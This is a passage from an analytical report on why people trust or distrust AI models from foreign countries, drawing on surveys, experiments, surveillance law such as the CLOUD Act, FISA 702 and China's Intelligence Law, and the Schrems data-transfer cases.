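Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular AI users in Shanghai in early 2025 for *Which AI do you trust?* in Melbourne Asia Review. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese tools and seldom gave technical reasons. A teacher was proud that China had its own AI and felt that using it was like supporting the home team. An office worker wanted her data to stay in China because she would know how to seek redress there if something went wrong.

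Some of the same people trusted ChatGPT more for sensitive subjects. A graduate student used DeepSeek to keep her information from the American government, but complained about her university to ChatGPT so that the Chinese government would not find out. A lawyer found ChatGPT more believable on the Chinese government's failings because it offered specific criticisms, whereas Chinese models gave stock answers. These cases show that a single score for trust in domestic AI may average over tasks for which the same person would choose different chatbots. A sample of twenty people in one city can't establish how common this reasoning is.

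### Rivalry and foreign ownership

A foreign label may matter more when people are thinking about conflict between countries. In one experiment in *One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, a study presented in Hong Kong, messages that portrayed technology as a national threat reduced people's positive feelings towards a foreign AI system. These messages gave people a reason to be afraid, which may explain why the study found more hostility than Liu and colleagues, whose participants only learned where the model came from.

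Another experiment in the study attributes the same model to the participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. With only the domestic and rival labels, researchers could not tell whether people dislike a model because it is foreign or because it comes from a rival. If people rate the open-source version as highly as the domestic one and only the rival's version lower, they are reacting to the rivalry. *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* concludes that people judge AI by its geopolitical identity as well as its capabilities.

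Rivalry with another country can also make people trust companies at home more. In *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, researchers reminded some Chinese internet users of the competition over AI or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies, particularly men and people with a college education, even though they included no new evidence about how well those companies protect data. The researchers think nationalism is the likely reason.

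Some people may want their government to restrict foreign AI even if they would use it themselves. In a pilot study reported in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, Zhang and Zu asked 199 Americans whether the government should encourage or restrict a technology such as AI. Answers averaged 3.04, and foreign ownership lowered support by 0.58 points. When the analysis allowed the effect of the owner's friendliness to depend on whether the owner was a democracy, the estimated drop shrank to 0.39 points and was no longer statistically significant.

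The pilot also varied how advanced the technology was. Average support for domestic technology was 3.5 whether it was ordinary or advanced, but support for a competitor country's technology fell from 2.9 to 2.6 when it was advanced. If a larger study confirms this, a foreign developer might not gain political acceptance by building a better model, and might lose some. The pilot's sample is too small to support much, and its averages and regression give opposite results on whether people prefer technology from friendly countries to technology from competitors.

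### Server location in Europe and the United States

In experiments with Europeans, researchers have varied where data is stored without naming a foreign developer. Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, described an imaginary app that reads a user's email and helps improve their writing. They told 890 Americans and 844 Europeans that the app stored its data in the European Union, the United States or Hong Kong. People were 8 to 11 percentage points more willing to use it if the data was in the EU rather than Hong Kong.

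A server in the participant's own jurisdiction added another 4 to 6 points, but when the researchers analyzed the two groups separately, this home advantage was significant only for the Americans. Europeans' preference for European servers may therefore reflect confidence in EU privacy law more than loyalty to home. Loyalty cannot explain why Americans also responded to the European location.

The server's location had a modest influence on people's answers, and their general feelings about such apps were a much better predictor. The experimental treatments alone explained 2% of the variation in answers (an R-squared of 0.02). Adding people's age, gender and attitudes to privacy, risk and AI raised this to 30%.

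A Swiss study, *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), asked people whether they would donate their chatbot conversations to help develop an open-source civic AI. Among 102 participants who could set their own terms, 47% chose to store the data in Switzerland and 69% chose either Switzerland or the EU. As with the email app, this is a preference about where data goes. Someone might accept an American company's model on a Swiss server, or distrust the company wherever its servers are.

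### Choosing an AI and listening to one

The studies reached different conclusions about whether an AI's nationality affects behaviour, perhaps because they measured different behaviours. Liu and colleagues assigned participants a chatbot and found that its nationality label did not change how much it persuaded them. Shen and colleagues measured whether people would adopt an AI's content and found that nationality sometimes mattered. A person might refuse to open a Chinese app but, after starting a conversation, find its arguments as convincing as another chatbot's. An experiment could test this by letting participants decline the conversation or switch to another chatbot.

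People choose more freely in an experiment when they don't have to give anything up for a preference. Researchers can introduce trade-offs with a discrete-choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between products that differ in several ways at once. If a domestic label raises a chatbot's appeal by 0.6 units and each extra dollar of monthly price lowers it by 0.2, the label is worth three dollars a month to the average participant. The same method could show how many more wrong answers people would accept from a domestic model.

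Some choice experiments on AI assistants leave out the developer's nationality. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), people chose between plans that varied in price, human review of conversations, use of conversations for training and sponsored answers. Fewer than half the respondents had heard of DeepSeek, so many had probably never faced a choice between an American and a Chinese chatbot. In *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, Lee and Yang (2026) planned a larger experiment in which about 5,000 Americans would each make ten choices. It varies price, performance and whether the provider is a private company or a public body. Either design could add the developer's home country as an attribute.

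In *Who supports digital sovereignty regarding artificial intelligence?*, König and Leidorf-Tidå surveyed people in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden about a similar trade-off. The survey examines support for greater European control over AI even if it means promoting applications that cost more and perform worse. People may answer this public policy question differently from one about their own subscription, since they would not personally bear all of the higher prices and worse performance.

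Experiments in the United States and China also compare a foreign model with a strong domestic one. In countries without a strong domestic model, an experiment would need to compare two foreign labels. Americans' lower goodwill trust in a Chinese model is a poor guide to how people there would respond, because it combines a preference for their own country's model with wariness of a rival. People in Kenya, for example, may regard neither the United States nor China as a rival.

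## Trust in foreign companies and in the governments behind them

Most participants in these experiments learned only which country an AI came from. Outside an experiment, people also deal with a company with a name and a record, and with a home government that can give the company orders. Business scholars have long studied why foreign companies struggle to gain acceptance, and pollsters now ask the public about foreign companies, regulators and AI models. The polls differ in how they rank the United States and China, largely because their questions cover different things.

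### The costs of being foreign

In his 1960 doctoral thesis, *The International Operations of National Firms*, the economist Stephen Hymer asked why companies run businesses abroad. Local companies know the country's language, law and politics better, and governments, suppliers and customers may discriminate against an outsider. A foreign company can therefore compete only if it has an advantage local companies lack, such as better technology.

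By this logic, ChatGPT's large share of use around the world shows that its advantages outweigh any reluctance to use an American product, but not that people abroad are indifferent to its being American. A Brazilian company with an equally good and cheap chatbot might win over many of ChatGPT's Brazilian users.

Later scholars used the term "liability of foreignness" for these extra costs, which a company bears abroad but its local rivals do not. Srilata Zaheer's *Overcoming the Liability of Foreignness* (1995) traced them to distance, unfamiliarity with the host country, host-country attitudes such as economic nationalism, and home-country restrictions such as limits on selling advanced technology to certain buyers.

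Zaheer looked for a disadvantage for foreign companies in currency trading, where it seemed least likely to exist because a dollar is the same whoever sells it and banks trade in a worldwide electronic market. The study compared 24 trading rooms that Western and Japanese banks ran in New York and Tokyo, and found that foreign rooms were at a disadvantage even there. Practices inherited from the parent bank helped, but copying successful local banks proved difficult. The sample was small and the rooms' customers were mostly professionals, so the result does not show how much public distrust harms a company.

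Distance adds little to a developer's expenses, because an AI service can send an answer across an ocean almost instantly. Unfamiliarity with a foreign market is a bigger obstacle. A model may handle Wolof poorly, or recommend a drug that Senegalese clinics don't stock, but the developer can fix these problems if it thinks the market is worth the money. Attitudes in the host country and restrictions imposed by the home government are harder to deal with, because the developer controls neither.

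### Useful, proper or taken for granted

Foreign companies also need legitimacy, and *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three kinds. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when people accept it because it serves their interests, and moral legitimacy when they judge that what it does is right. It has cognitive legitimacy when people understand it so readily, or take it so much for granted, that they hardly think to question it.

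A programmer in Nairobi who uses Alibaba's Qwen because it is free gives the company pragmatic legitimacy, which may last only until a better free model appears. Better performance doesn't resolve moral objections, however. If a nurses' union thinks it is wrong for an American company to profit from patients' records, raising the model's accuracy from 92% to 96% will not change its mind.

Suchman thought that taken-for-granted legitimacy was the hardest kind to obtain and the most durable. Google Search may have it in Japan. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), published by the polling company Morning Consult, found that Google Search was the most trusted brand in the country, ahead of Panasonic and Toyota. Few chatbots are old enough to have this kind of legitimacy, but a ministry that has used one for ten years may no longer think of it as a foreign company's product.

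### Judged by the conduct of compatriots

In *Organizational Legitimacy Under Conditions of Complexity*, Tatiana Kostova and Srilata Zaheer (1999) explained why multinational companies find it hard to gain legitimacy. Officials and the public in a host country usually know less about a foreign company than about a local one, so they rely on stereotypes about its home country or industry and may hold it to stricter standards. They also judge it by the conduct of similar companies, an effect Kostova and Zaheer called legitimacy spillover, and bad conduct affects their judgment more than good conduct.

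A new Chinese AI company with a clean record may therefore be distrusted because of what other Chinese companies, or the Chinese government, have done. An American company may lose trust abroad because of a rival's data leak or U.S. tariffs. The paper is theoretical, however, and doesn't measure how large these spillovers are.

People in Australia and Canada appear to distinguish between ChatGPT and Gemini rather than judge American developers as a group. Laughlin reports Morning Consult's figures for net trust, the share of adults who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust in ChatGPT fell by 6.5 points in Australia, while net trust in Gemini rose by 3.2. In Canada, ChatGPT fell by 3.1 points and Gemini rose by 0.5. This is a rough check, but if people judged American developers as a group, trust in the two products should have risen or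 fallen together.

American opinion of DeepSeek is another check, since stereotypes should strongly affect trust in a company from a rival country. In spring 2026, 16% of Americans trusted DeepSeek, 16% distrusted it and 68% had no opinion. It ranked eighth of nine AI brands on net trust, ahead of Elon Musk's xAI, an American company that 11% distrusted and 80% had no opinion of. Among people with an opinion, about half distrusted DeepSeek, compared with 55% for xAI and 42% for OpenAI. Being Chinese may well reduce trust in DeepSeek somewhat, but an American company can be trusted even less because of its own reputation.

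### Domestic and foreign companies

The public relations firm Edelman (2026) ran the largest of these polls on companies, surveying almost 34,000 people online in 28 countries in October and November 2025. It asked part of the sample how much they trusted global companies headquartered in each of fifteen countries "to do what is right". That wording is closer to goodwill trust than to competence trust. The figures for foreign companies are averages over all the listed countries except the respondent's own.

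| Country surveyed | Trust domestic companies (%) | Trust foreign companies (%) | Domestic advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 75 | 44 | 31 |
| Germany | 63 | 34 | 29 |
| Japan | 58 | 29 | 29 |
| Britain | 68 | 43 | 25 |
| China | 90 | 73 | 17 |
| United States | 60 | 44 | 16 |
| Mexico | 66 | 55 | 11 |
| Brazil | 60 | 53 | 7 |

In all eight countries, respondents are more likely to trust a domestic company than a foreign one, but the size of the gap varies a great deal. Japanese respondents are half as likely to trust a foreign company as a domestic one, while in Brazil the gap is small.

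Trust levels are hard to compare between countries. Chinese respondents trust foreign companies more than Germans trust German ones, which probably reflects differences in how readily people express trust more than differences between the companies. On Edelman's general index, which averages trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations, China scores 80 and Japan 38. Comparing trust in domestic and foreign companies within the same country avoids much of this problem.

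Trust in foreign companies also depends on which country they come from, so someone who tells a pollster that they distrust foreign companies may have no objection to a Japanese one. When Edelman left out each country's own citizens, 66% of respondents trusted Japanese companies, 65% Canadian and German ones, 52% American ones and 44% Chinese ones. Japanese companies are trusted more abroad than at home, where the figure is 58%. The 8-point gap between American and Chinese companies is smaller than the 14-point gap between Japanese and American ones.

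None of these questions mentions AI, and a respondent thinking of a "global company" from Germany may well have a car maker in mind. Applying the answers to particular products would also be misleading. Japan, for example, has the lowest trust in foreign companies of the eight countries, yet its most trusted brand is an American search engine.

Edelman found that 34% of respondents would support reducing the number of foreign companies "even if it meant higher prices". Edelman's *Top 10 Findings* (2026), a summary of the same survey, says these respondents would also accept fewer choices. Agreement meant choosing one of the top four points on a nine-point scale, so the remaining 66% includes people in the middle as well as those who disagreed. The published question doesn't specify how much higher prices would be, so someone who agreed might change their mind on learning that a domestic chatbot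 costs twice as much.

Edelman sells advice to companies on how to earn trust, so it has a commercial interest in finding that trust is declining. Its interpretations therefore call for more caution than its percentages. It calls the preference for domestic companies "geopolitical insularity" and recommends that multinationals respond by investing in long-term local relationships. But among people who said that recent events had affected their trust, 30% had lost trust in foreign business leaders and 24% had gained it, a net fall of 6 points, compared with a net fall of 16 points for leaders of their own national government.

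### Regulators in Brussels, Washington and Beijing

Users abroad depend partly on a developer's home government, because it can inspect and punish the developer. Polls on which governments people trust to do this seem to conflict. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that people around the world trust the European Union more than the United States or China to regulate AI effectively. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN ran the headline *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026). The two rely on different surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

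The earlier survey, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), asked adults in 25 countries how much they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Across those countries, the median share with at least some trust was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents the results of the later survey, which covered 37 countries. Pew asked about foreign regulators in only some of them. Median trust across seven middle-income countries was 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026).

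The 16-point difference between the 2025 and 2026 figures for China is not a reliable measure of how trust changed over the year, because the 2025 survey included sixteen high-income countries, where trust in China was mostly low, and the 2026 medians include none. The 2025 answers from the nine middle-income countries alone (Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey) give a different result.

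| Regulator | 25 countries, 2025 (median %) | Nine middle-income countries, 2025 (median %) | Seven middle-income countries, 2026 (median %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53 | 42 | 34 |
| United States | 37 | 50 | 35 |
| China | 27 | 39 | 43 |

Leaving out the rich countries raises China's 2025 median from 27% to 39% only because it changes which countries are counted. Most of China's apparent rise then disappears, and the more striking change is a 15-point fall for the United States.

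That fall isn't a trend either, because at most two of the seven countries can also be among the nine. The News International lists Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem, which Pew Research Center (2026) counts as one place, as the five places where people trusted China most. Pew surveyed none of them on this subject in 2025.

With so few countries, the medians depend heavily on which ones are included. In 2025, trust in China ranged from 27% in India to 79% in Nigeria. If Pew had left India and Kenya out of that year's survey, the medians for the other seven middle-income countries would have been 39% for China, 36% for the EU and 35% for the United States. Those figures, which come entirely from 2025 answers, are very close to the 2026 medians.

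Opinion may still have changed, though the published medians can't show by how much. The News International quotes Pew researcher Moira Fagan as saying that people in many middle-income countries like China more than they did a year earlier, which probably affects their answers about regulation.

Country figures from 2025 are more informative than either set of medians because they show that people don't always prefer their own regulator. In India, 89% trusted their own country to regulate AI and 64% trusted the United States. But only 46% of Nigerians trusted Nigeria, while 79% trusted the United States and the same share trusted China. In Greece, 22% trusted their own country, fewer than trusted the EU (38%), the United States (37%) or China (34%). Where people think poorly of their own government, the domestic advantage that Edelman found for companies may therefore not extend to regulators.

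Users in Argentina or Kenya who hope the US government will regulate OpenAI well are relying on a regulator that about half of Americans also distrust. In Pew's 2025 survey, 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI and 47% did not. Stanford HAI cites a survey in which only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Pew asked about trust in "their country" rather than in the government, which may explain some of the difference.

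People can trust a government to regulate AI without trusting AI from its country. The EU was the most trusted to regulate AI in 2025, although few people use European models. People may also trust Beijing to control its companies effectively but dislike what it would use that control for. Because the survey question was about regulating AI "effectively", the answers are better evidence of whether people think a foreign regulator is competent than of whether they think it has their interests at heart.

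### Whose models people trust

In June 2026 the London consultancy Public First published a poll about the models themselves, with more than 18,000 respondents in fifteen countries. It covered rich countries such as Canada, France, Germany and the United States, and emerging economies such as Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria, but not China.

In eleven of the poll's fifteen countries, people tended to think China was ahead of the United States in AI. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports a "clear majority" for this view in each of the eleven. Flanders-China's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports at least 40% in Canada, Britain and France, so China may have been the most common answer there without reaching half. In Germany, only 23% thought the United States was ahead.

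Many Americans are unsure whether China or the United States is more advanced in AI. EMARKETER's *Americans doubt US AI leadership as China gains an edge in perception* reports that in a Pew survey from the same month, 36% of Americans said China was and 12% said the United States was. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reports that another 33% were not sure.

Public First's trust ranking differed considerably from its capability ranking. The Next Web reports that people trusted models from their own country most, then Japanese models, with American models just behind. Chinese models drew both strong trust and strong distrust. American models also met some distrust, with 19% of people outside the United States saying they did not trust them.

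Liu and colleagues found a similar contrast. Labeling a chatbot as Chinese lowered Americans' trust in its goodwill but not in its competence. Public First's poll suggests that people in other countries may make the same distinction.

A single trust score would hide how divided opinion of Chinese models is. Suppose that 40% of people in one country trust a model, 40% distrust it and 20% don't know. The model's net trust is zero, the same as DeepSeek's in the United States, where most people have no opinion. A developer would have to persuade opponents in the first country but mostly make itself known in the United States.

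Japan's high position is probably a fairly pure case of the halo effect, with people relying on their impression of Japan or of Japanese companies. American chatbots dominate worldwide use, so few people outside Japan can have much experience of a Japanese model. Japanese companies also came first in Edelman's ranking. The preference for domestic models may be partly a halo effect too, since many countries have no widely used model of their own.

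If so, foreign trust in a Japanese developer is untested. After the developer's first serious failure, people would have more to judge it by than Japan's reputation for reliability.

### How much a country's image explains

People who view a country favourably are more likely to trust it to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, a chapter of the 2025 report, found this pattern for the United States in every other country surveyed and for China in all 25 countries. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. For China, the figures were 55% and 21%.

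These differences are large, but they would produce smaller changes in national totals. Even if liking the United States caused the entire 45-point difference in Turkey, a shift from disliking to liking it among a tenth of the population would raise trust in US regulation of AI by only 4.5 points.

Liking a country is probably not the only reason people trust it to regulate AI, because trust also varies with political leaning and excitement about AI. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15% on the left. Among Brazilians, 58% of those who were mainly excited about AI trusted the United States to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. Excited people were also generally more trusting of China, the EU and their own country. Some apparent confidence in a particular government may therefore be optimism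 about AI.

Laughlin reports net trust in ChatGPT for 28 countries, ranging from +80 in Nigeria to +3 in Canada. Although ChatGPT is an American product, its net trust is higher in 21 of the other 27 countries than in the United States, where it is +18. Across the 20 countries outside the United States that were also in Pew's 2025 survey, net trust in ChatGPT correlates at 0.71 with trust in the United States as an AI regulator (0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). On its own, this looks like strong support for the idea that people's view of the United States extends to its AI.

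But trust in China as a regulator predicts trust in ChatGPT just as well, with a correlation of 0.73. Since a good opinion of Beijing can hardly explain trust in an American chatbot, people in some countries are probably more willing to trust anyone involved in AI, whether Chinese or American. Leaving out Nigeria, an extreme case, lowers the two correlations to 0.58 and 0.62 but doesn't change the conclusion. The surveys were about a year apart, and twenty countries are too few to separate optimism about AI from views of the United States.

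Individual countries depart from the pattern in both directions. Only 24% of Mexicans trusted the United States to regulate AI, but ChatGPT's net trust in Mexico is +48. More Canadians (33%) trusted the United States to regulate AI, but ChatGPT's net trust in Canada is +3. Distrust of American regulation therefore can't be the only reason Canadians are wary of ChatGPT, because Mexicans would then be even warier.

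Changes over time are a better test because they compare each country with itself. *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Miner, 2026) reports that views of the United States had recently worsened and views of China had improved, so people in most of the countries surveyed now saw China more positively. If a country's image largely determined trust in its AI, trust in ChatGPT should have fallen in most places.

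Between April 2025 and April 2026, ChatGPT's net trust rose in twelve of the fifteen countries for which Laughlin gives a change, including Indonesia (11 points), India (9.9), Brazil (8.2), France (4.7) and Germany (4.5). It fell in Australia, Canada and the United States, and the American fall can't be a reaction to the product being foreign. Gemini's net trust rose in all fifteen. These gains came despite America's worsening image, which may have made them smaller.

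China's better image did not make its models the most trusted. In Public First's poll, published a month before Miner's report, American models ranked near the top for trust, while Chinese models divided opinion. The two surveys covered different countries, so this comparison is rough.

Trust seems strongly linked to country image for governments, but much less so for products that people already know. Older research on country of origin predicts this, since people rely less on a product's origin once they have used it. Hundreds of millions of people can judge ChatGPT by their own experience, but very few have any experience of Chinese or American regulators, so most judge them by their general view of the country.

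If experience weakens the link, country image should matter more to Chinese developers than to American ones in most of the world. Fewer people have knowingly used a Chinese chatbot, and many who use Chinese models do so through a local company's product that doesn't name the model. A better opinion of China could therefore do more to win new users for DeepSeek or Alibaba than a worse opinion of the United States would do to drive away OpenAI's existing users. For the same reason, a Chinese government scandal would hurt Chinese companies more than an American one would hurt American companies.

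## Data sovereignty and the fear of a foreign government's power over AI

Some officials distrust foreign AI because they fear that the developer's home government will use its legal power over the company against people abroad. This fear is more specific than a poor opinion of the developer's country. Officials often express it in terms of data sovereignty, the claim that data produced in a country should be subject to that country's law and control.

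Data sovereignty is a country's control over its data, while privacy is a person's claim to control who knows things about them. If health ministry officials browse patients' records out of curiosity, they violate the patients' privacy, but the data is still under national control. Data localisation rules require companies to store data inside the country. They don't guarantee sovereignty, because an American court can still order an American company to hand over Kenyan records stored in Nairobi.

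Governments sometimes use sovereignty to justify protectionism, which shelters domestic companies from foreign competition. One rough test for protectionism is whether a rule also restricts domestic companies. A government that worries about foreign access to health records should object just as much when a local hospital group stores them on an American cloud. If the rule affects only foreign sellers, it probably has more to do with helping local ones.

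### An argument in five steps

The case against foreign AI usually runs like this:

1. The developer, or the company that hosts its model, must obey its home country's law.
2. That law lets the home government obtain data, cut off the service or influence the model's answers.
3. The government might do so against users abroad.
4. Those users could not detect or resist it.
5. So host countries should restrict foreign AI or replace it.

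Western governments used much the same argument against Huawei and TikTok, and many Europeans now apply it to American cloud companies.

The first premise is the easiest to accept, since a company's home government can fine it and arrest its executives. But a company can only hand over data it has. If a ministry uses DeepSeek's model through an American cloud provider, the provider holds the ministry's prompts and must obey American law. DeepSeek never receives them, so Chinese officials cannot get them from DeepSeek.

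### What home governments can demand

Storing data in the host country does not protect it from an American warrant if an American company controls it. Microsoft contested a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland, and Congress settled the question in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act. The *CLOUD Act* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2018) requires providers of communication and remote computing services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States.

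The act is narrower than its reputation suggests, however. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, a court must issue the warrants in question, and they require probable cause to believe that the communications contain evidence of a crime. The U.S. Department of Justice presents the act as a way to help foreign partners get evidence from American companies faster. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* argues that companies outside the United States can put data beyond the exclusive reach of American law by changing how their cloud is managed, one of the ideas behind "sovereign clouds".

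Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a better reason for foreigners to worry. It allows surveillance for intelligence gathering rather than criminal investigation, without a court order for each target. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit general procedures to a special court. If the court approves them, the U.S. government chooses the targets, who must be foreigners believed to be abroad, and directs companies to help collect their communications.

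The U.S. Code's *Additional Procedures Regarding Certain Persons Outside the United States* defines a provider to include remote computing services and most other services with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers probably fits this definition. The law's listed limits on collecting communications mostly protect Americans and people in the United States. They give foreigners abroad little protection beyond a rule against collecting messages that merely mention a surveillance target.

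American agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). That is about one target for every 23,000 people outside the United States, though the agencies also collect the messages of anyone who writes to a target.

Surveillance under Section 702 continues even though the provision has expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that it expired automatically on 12 June 2026, but that existing court authorisations remain valid until their own end dates. Lawmakers have said that the court approved the latest one in March for a year. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the end date as 17 March 2027 and reports that senior Democrats want to renew the law before the new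 Congress takes office. If Congress does not renew it, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would help foreign users far more than the reform Congress is debating, a warrant requirement for searching Americans' communications.

China's law imposes a broader duty to cooperate. Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand such help. Article 16 lets their staff question people and examine files, and Article 17 lets them requisition communications equipment and buildings. Anyone who obstructs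 them risks up to fifteen days' detention or, in serious cases, prosecution. Article 10 provides for intelligence work both in China and abroad.

Articles 8 and 19 of the law require agencies to respect human rights and forbid them to abuse their powers or leak personal information, and Article 27 lets people report violations. But the law doesn't require a judge to approve a demand for cooperation. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by the Canadian intelligence service, describes the law as codifying existing practice and adding some new principles. If that is right, repealing the law would not free Chinese companies from such demands.

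A company can challenge a Section 702 directive in court, and the American government publishes yearly statistics on its surveillance. The Chinese law provides for neither. The American safeguards may do little to reassure a foreigner who wants to keep records from both governments, because the court approves procedures and doesn't decide whether a particular foreigner should be a target.

The second premise is weakest on influence over a model's answers. The CLOUD Act and Section 702 deal with obtaining information, and neither authorises officials to change what a chatbot tells people. The duty under Chinese law to "support, assist and cooperate" is vague enough to include such changes, and Chinese models already censor some political subjects.

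### The Schrems cases

European judges have examined whether American law protects foreigners well enough. EU law lets companies send personal data freely to another country only if the European Commission finds that the country protects the data adequately. The Commission has made three such findings for the United States, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has overturned two of them in cases involving Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner.

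The court struck down the first arrangement, Safe Harbor, in 2015. According to the ACLU's *Top European Court Invalidates U.S.–E.U. Data-Transfer Agreement*, this followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance. The court struck down its replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020. According to Privacy SOS, it did so mainly because American surveillance programmes were too broad, as Section 702 set no limits on the power it gave, and because Europeans had no enforceable rights against the programmes in American courts.

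Data transfers continued despite the ruling. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020) notes that the judges upheld standard contractual clauses, which are model contracts in which the recipient promises to protect the data.

The third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, has been in force since 2023. It lets Europeans complain about surveillance to a new Data Protection Review Court. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, argued that this court was not independent and that the safeguards on bulk collection were too weak. The EU's General Court rejected his challenge in September 2025. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which has yet to rule (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, concluded that the framework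 remained politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington.

In June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and EU law requires this oversight to be independent. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, published by noyb, the group Schrems founded, counts 259 places where the Commission's decision relies on the FTC and argues that the framework has collapsed. EU and US officials disagree with noyb. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, quotes the Commission's Louisa Klingvall as saying that the ruling mainly affects the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data.

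Klingvall's distinction is fair, but it doesn't address noyb's other objection. The Data Protection Review Court is part of the US Justice Department, and its independence depends on an executive order that the president can change. Schrems's lawyers were drafting a new challenge in August.

These cases support the second premise, because the judges found that American law gave the state too much power over Europeans' data and Europeans too little protection. The cases don't show that any agency misused a particular person's messages, and the rulings didn't drive Europeans away from American services. Duball reports that more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the framework in November 2026.

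### Losing access

A company's home government can also stop it from serving someone. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. According to *Life under sanctions*, the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

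Microsoft (2025) said that it never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, and that it was in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated this denial but would not explain how Khan lost access. The court also declined to comment. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence to the British Parliament on the matter and asked for a correction. Microsoft maintains that the ICC decided who had access.

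The International Criminal Court (ICC) case is weaker evidence than people often suggest, since the court as a whole kept its services. But even by Microsoft's version of events, Khan, a senior ICC official, lost his email account because of American sanctions. If the ICC disconnected him itself, perhaps to protect its other accounts, then the sanctions cut off his email without anyone having to order Microsoft to do anything.

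Microsoft has since tried to reassure Europeans by promising to use "all legal avenues available" to fight any government order to suspend its European cloud operations, Fortune reported. This offers some protection, but the company would still have to obey if it lost in court. According to heise online, Microsoft's lawyers have also concluded that the company merely provides a technical platform, so customers must decide which of their employees get access. No court appears to have tested this view.

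In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned Nayara, Reuters reported. Microsoft restored the services after Nayara went to court. The sanctions came from neither the customer's country nor the supplier's, so a customer who knows only its supplier's home country can't identify every government that might interrupt its service.

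AI developers also exclude customers when no government has ordered them to. OpenAI began blocking access from China to its API in 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate. It explained that the law in the owners' home country may require them to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. Anthropic thus accepts the first two premises of the argument and applies them to its customers.

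China may soon restrict access as well. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a draft from October that would control exports of 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and future open-source exports would get simplified licensing. A ministry that has already downloaded a Chinese model could therefore keep it, but its access to the next version might depend on a licence from Beijing.

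### Whether it would happen, and who would notice

The third premise, that a government might use these powers against foreign users, is clearly true for some users. Section 702 exists to collect foreigners' communications, and the sanctions on Khan were deliberate. The likelihood depends on the user. A foreign intelligence agency has much more reason to want a defence minister's questions to a chatbot than a nurse's questions about a rash, although a complete patient database would interest it more than the nurse's questions because it might include the minister.

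Governments also have commercial reasons to hold back. At a hearing transcribed in the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026), the MP Charlie Maynard asked whether Britain should worry about its dependence on Microsoft after Trump had threatened eight allies with tariffs over Greenland. Microsoft's Hugh Milward replied that the company's British data centres are "not on wheels" and that the American government has an interest in continuing to export technology. The second point has some force, but the first doesn't address the worry, because a company can stop serving a customer without moving its data centres.

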